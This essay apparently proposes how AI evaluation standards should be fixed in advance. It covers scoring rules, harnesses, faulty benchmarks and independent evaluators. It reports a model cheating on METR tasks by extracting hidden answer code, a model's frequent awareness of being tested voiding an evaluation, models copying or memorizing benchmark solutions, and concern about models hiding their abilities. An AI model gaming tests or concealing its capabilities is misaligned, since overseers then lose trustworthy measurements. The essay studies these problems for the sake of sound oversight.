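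*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. Declining seems right, but without a verdict the developer may release the model anyway. A standard should state beforehand how often a model must recognize that it is being tested for the test to be void, and should count a void test as not passed.

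### Scoring decided after the run

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such runs:

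| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

If a safety framework had required new safeguards at 50 hours, the model would have been below the threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two. METR's standard rule was to count cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This judgment was reasonable, but a standard based on the time horizon alone wouldn't have allowed it.

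METR's rule is strict for a company that wants to show how capable its model is, but lenient for one that wants to show its model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the task, but it has shown a skill that matters for security, so a safety standard shouldn't simply record a failure. It could require a retest on a repaired task and treat the model as above the threshold until the retest is done.

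Routine problems such as interrupted runs also need rules. In *FIRE* (2026), a study of how to make agents more reliable, limits on access to the model interrupted some runs. The researchers set a rule for replacing these runs before repeating any of them. So that they couldn't choose the better result, they kept the original if the attempt was fair and otherwise used the first fair result from the repeats. When the connection failed repeatedly on one task, they counted that task as a failure.

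The software around a model, called the *harness*, can matter as much as the scoring. It controls which tools the model has and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves its private reasoning and summarizes long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none".

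The dispute over the harness had begun after an earlier result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company. The standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move. With the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

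OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument was also reasonable, since customers use the model with those settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use its standard harness, because the harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

The right harness for a standard depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what customers will experience, the test should use the settings they will have. Testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires the best harness a determined user could build, which may be better than the developer's own. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30.2 percent to completing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

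### Promises tied to a faulty test

Fixing every detail in advance is also risky, because the test itself may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, and for a time most AI developers reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions or check for things the problem doesn't mention.

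That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16 percent of the full set. If a framework had required new safeguards when a model scored 90 percent, a model that hadn't memorized the answers might never have triggered them, however capable it was. Memorization could also raise a model's score. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

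OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems are broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

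A standard that named SWE-bench Verified and provided for a switch to its recommended successor would have replaced one faulty test with another.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a revision on 12 June 2026 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the revision the models ranked in a similar order but all scored higher.

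The correction would have affected some standards much more than others. A standard that set a fixed score would have had to change, because the same model now came closer to that score. A standard that compared a new model with an earlier one on the same test would have produced much the same result before and after. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of industry practice, calls the second kind a *relative capability assessment*. It can show that a new model is no more capable than one the developer already considers safe, but it doesn't help with the most important case, a model more capable than any before it.

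### Changing the test before the results

Since errors like these are common, a standard has to specify when and how the regulator can change the test. Epoch AI's correction of its benchmark is a fairly good example. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow once people had checked them. Epoch therefore committed to the correction a month before publishing the new scores, and it kept the old version available.

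Researchers have made such changes under tighter rules. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, found a flaw in its measurements during earlier tests. The researchers then amended the plan for their third test before reading any of its answers or scores. They added new measures and kept all the original ones, so readers can compare the two sets.

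A change made before the results are in can still be influenced by earlier results on the same test data. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered an evaluation on 1 October 2026 and amended it about 15 hours later, before the model to be released had made any predictions on the test. But Li had already used the same test data on another model, and three choices in the new design drew on those results. Li disclosed all three, and a standard should require such disclosure.

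If someone finds a defect after the results are in, it is usually safest to repair the tasks and rerun the test. Reinterpreting the old results is cheaper, but by then everyone knows which interpretation favours whom. For the most capable models, rerunning the test will often cost little compared with the value of the release.

### A complete standard for the agent

The table fills in the details for the software agent. The numbers are illustrative.

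| What to fix | For the software agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | In fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks like those of its customers, the agent enters a system it has no permission to use |
| Test version | 6,050 different tasks sampled from real work; one named version of the agent, with a new test after any major change |
| Elicitation effort and conditions | The tools, memory and reasoning settings that customers will have, with a stated budget for each task |
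| Odd cases | An attempted entry that the test software blocks is a failure. A crashed run gets one repeat, and a second crash is a failure. The test is void if the agent mentions being tested in more than 2 percent of runs |
| Error rates | At most a 5 percent chance, over all attempts, of passing agents that fail 1 in 1,000; an 88 percent chance that one failing 1 in 10,000 passes at the first attempt |
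| Number of attempts | Up to three, with new tasks and at most one failure each time; void tests count as attempts |
| Who holds the threshold | An outside evaluator, who keeps the tasks, runs the test and announces the result |
| Consequence | No release, and no use on the developer's own systems outside a sealed environment, until the agent passes |
| Revision | Only for a demonstrated fault in the tasks or scoring, in writing, before anyone sees results; both versions stay public |

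Allowing three attempts raises the number of tasks from 4,740 to 6,050, because each attempt gets only a third of the 5 percent. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for auditing AI systems that do research. Every audit that starts uses up part of an error budget, even if nobody finishes it.

The claim deserves the most thought. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means a thousand intrusions a day. A regulator might therefore want a rate of no more than 1 in 100,000, but showing this would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

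Even 6,050 different tasks would be expensive, and that many trials would be infeasible in a laboratory test with human volunteers. A regulator that can afford only 299 trials can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, if there are no failures. It should publish that weaker claim and look for other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can access.

The entry on elicitation has to be more demanding for a test of dangerous abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that testers have versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests, be able to add tools and train the model further, and check whether it is hiding its abilities. A standard could fix the budget for all this, as Epoch does for a benchmark in which an AI system has to prove or disprove unsolved mathematics problems, each at a set cost.

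### Preregistration, safety cases and outside evaluators

Several proposals cover parts of this list. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should agree on capability thresholds while designing a test rather than debate them during it. For tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that testers register the kinds of harm, the failure rates they could detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before anyone decides on release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether a test's developers registered its design before building it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* has one of the fullest lists, with the model, tools, budgets, stopping rules and analysis fixed before the system runs.

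Some researchers already work this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, questions and scoring programs before testing three frontier models, and its software stopped if a company supplied a different version of a model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a plan in March 2026 for models that did not exist yet, including a rule for which ones would qualify, and later tested six of them. That plan partly answers Anthropic's argument that developers can't specify tests far in advance. It worked because its task would still make sense for the next model, but such a task is harder to choose for an ability that no model has shown.

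*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) looks for signs that a model can safely stop reasoning early. The researchers promised not to relax their pass marks, and they reported that nothing met the strictest one. But they kept the plan in their own files instead of filing it with an outside registry. The stakes in all these studies were much lower than in the release of a frontier model. The studies show that advance standards are practical, but not that a company would keep to one when doing so is expensive.

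*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition of a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers start from that conclusion and can combine many kinds of evidence to support it, which suits AI because no single test covers every danger. But they can also build the argument around whatever results they have. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that some doubt usually remains even in a well-supported case, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

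Fixing acceptance criteria in advance would help with both problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template in which developers state numerical limits and declare beforehand how they will combine the measurements. The combination matters because small risks add up. If a developer accepts a 1 percent chance of each of ten independent disasters, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often don't address the total.

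A safety case and a registered test work well together. The safety case can explain why the software agent's failure rate matters and what else protects the customer, while the test measures that rate. If the safety case depends on a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer can't easily rewrite it after a bad result.

Neither approach settles who applies the standard. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from those who develop it, which helps, but both groups still work for the same company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one framework because it calls for outside testers only when the developer thinks a release warrants them, and does not commit the developer to having anyone repeat its evaluations.

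Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. The standard for the software agent should give the evaluator the right to publish whether the agent passed or failed, even if the details stay confidential.

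### Public rules and secret questions

One objection to publishing a standard is that developers will train their models on the test. SWE-bench Verified shows that this can happen even without deliberate cheating, because its problems and solutions were already on the internet. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and marking them with *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that help developers filter the files out of training data.

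It is better to publish the rules and keep the questions secret, as suggested earlier for the government's classified benchmark. Epoch publishes FrontierMath's instructions, scoring rule and limit on the length of an attempt, along with 12 sample problems, and keeps the other 326 private. A developer can find out exactly how Epoch will test its model without seeing the questions. The one large exception is OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. A regulator shouldn't allow this for a test used to decide whether a model can be released.

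If the questions are secret, the evaluator could change them after seeing how a model performs. It can rule this out by publishing a *hash* of the test files beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. *Don't Pick a Winner* fixed its data, scoring program and hypotheses this way. After the test, the evaluator can show the files to an auditor, who checks that the codes match.

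In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which companies compete for high scores and customers care about how well the models serve them. In the simulation, hiding the questions and the weight given to each skill brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis, not a forecast. A regulator would have to publish the weights anyway, because they are part of the standard.

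Secret questions also become less reliable with use. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question, so the evaluator should assume that the developer could have kept a copy. The software agent therefore gets new tasks at each attempt. Epoch AI has avoided this problem almost entirely in mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no answer to leak. The problems are stated in a formal language that lets a computer check a proof. Tests of weapons knowledge can't easily use this method, because evaluators can't safely ask a model to solve an open problem in weapon design and then check whether the solution works.
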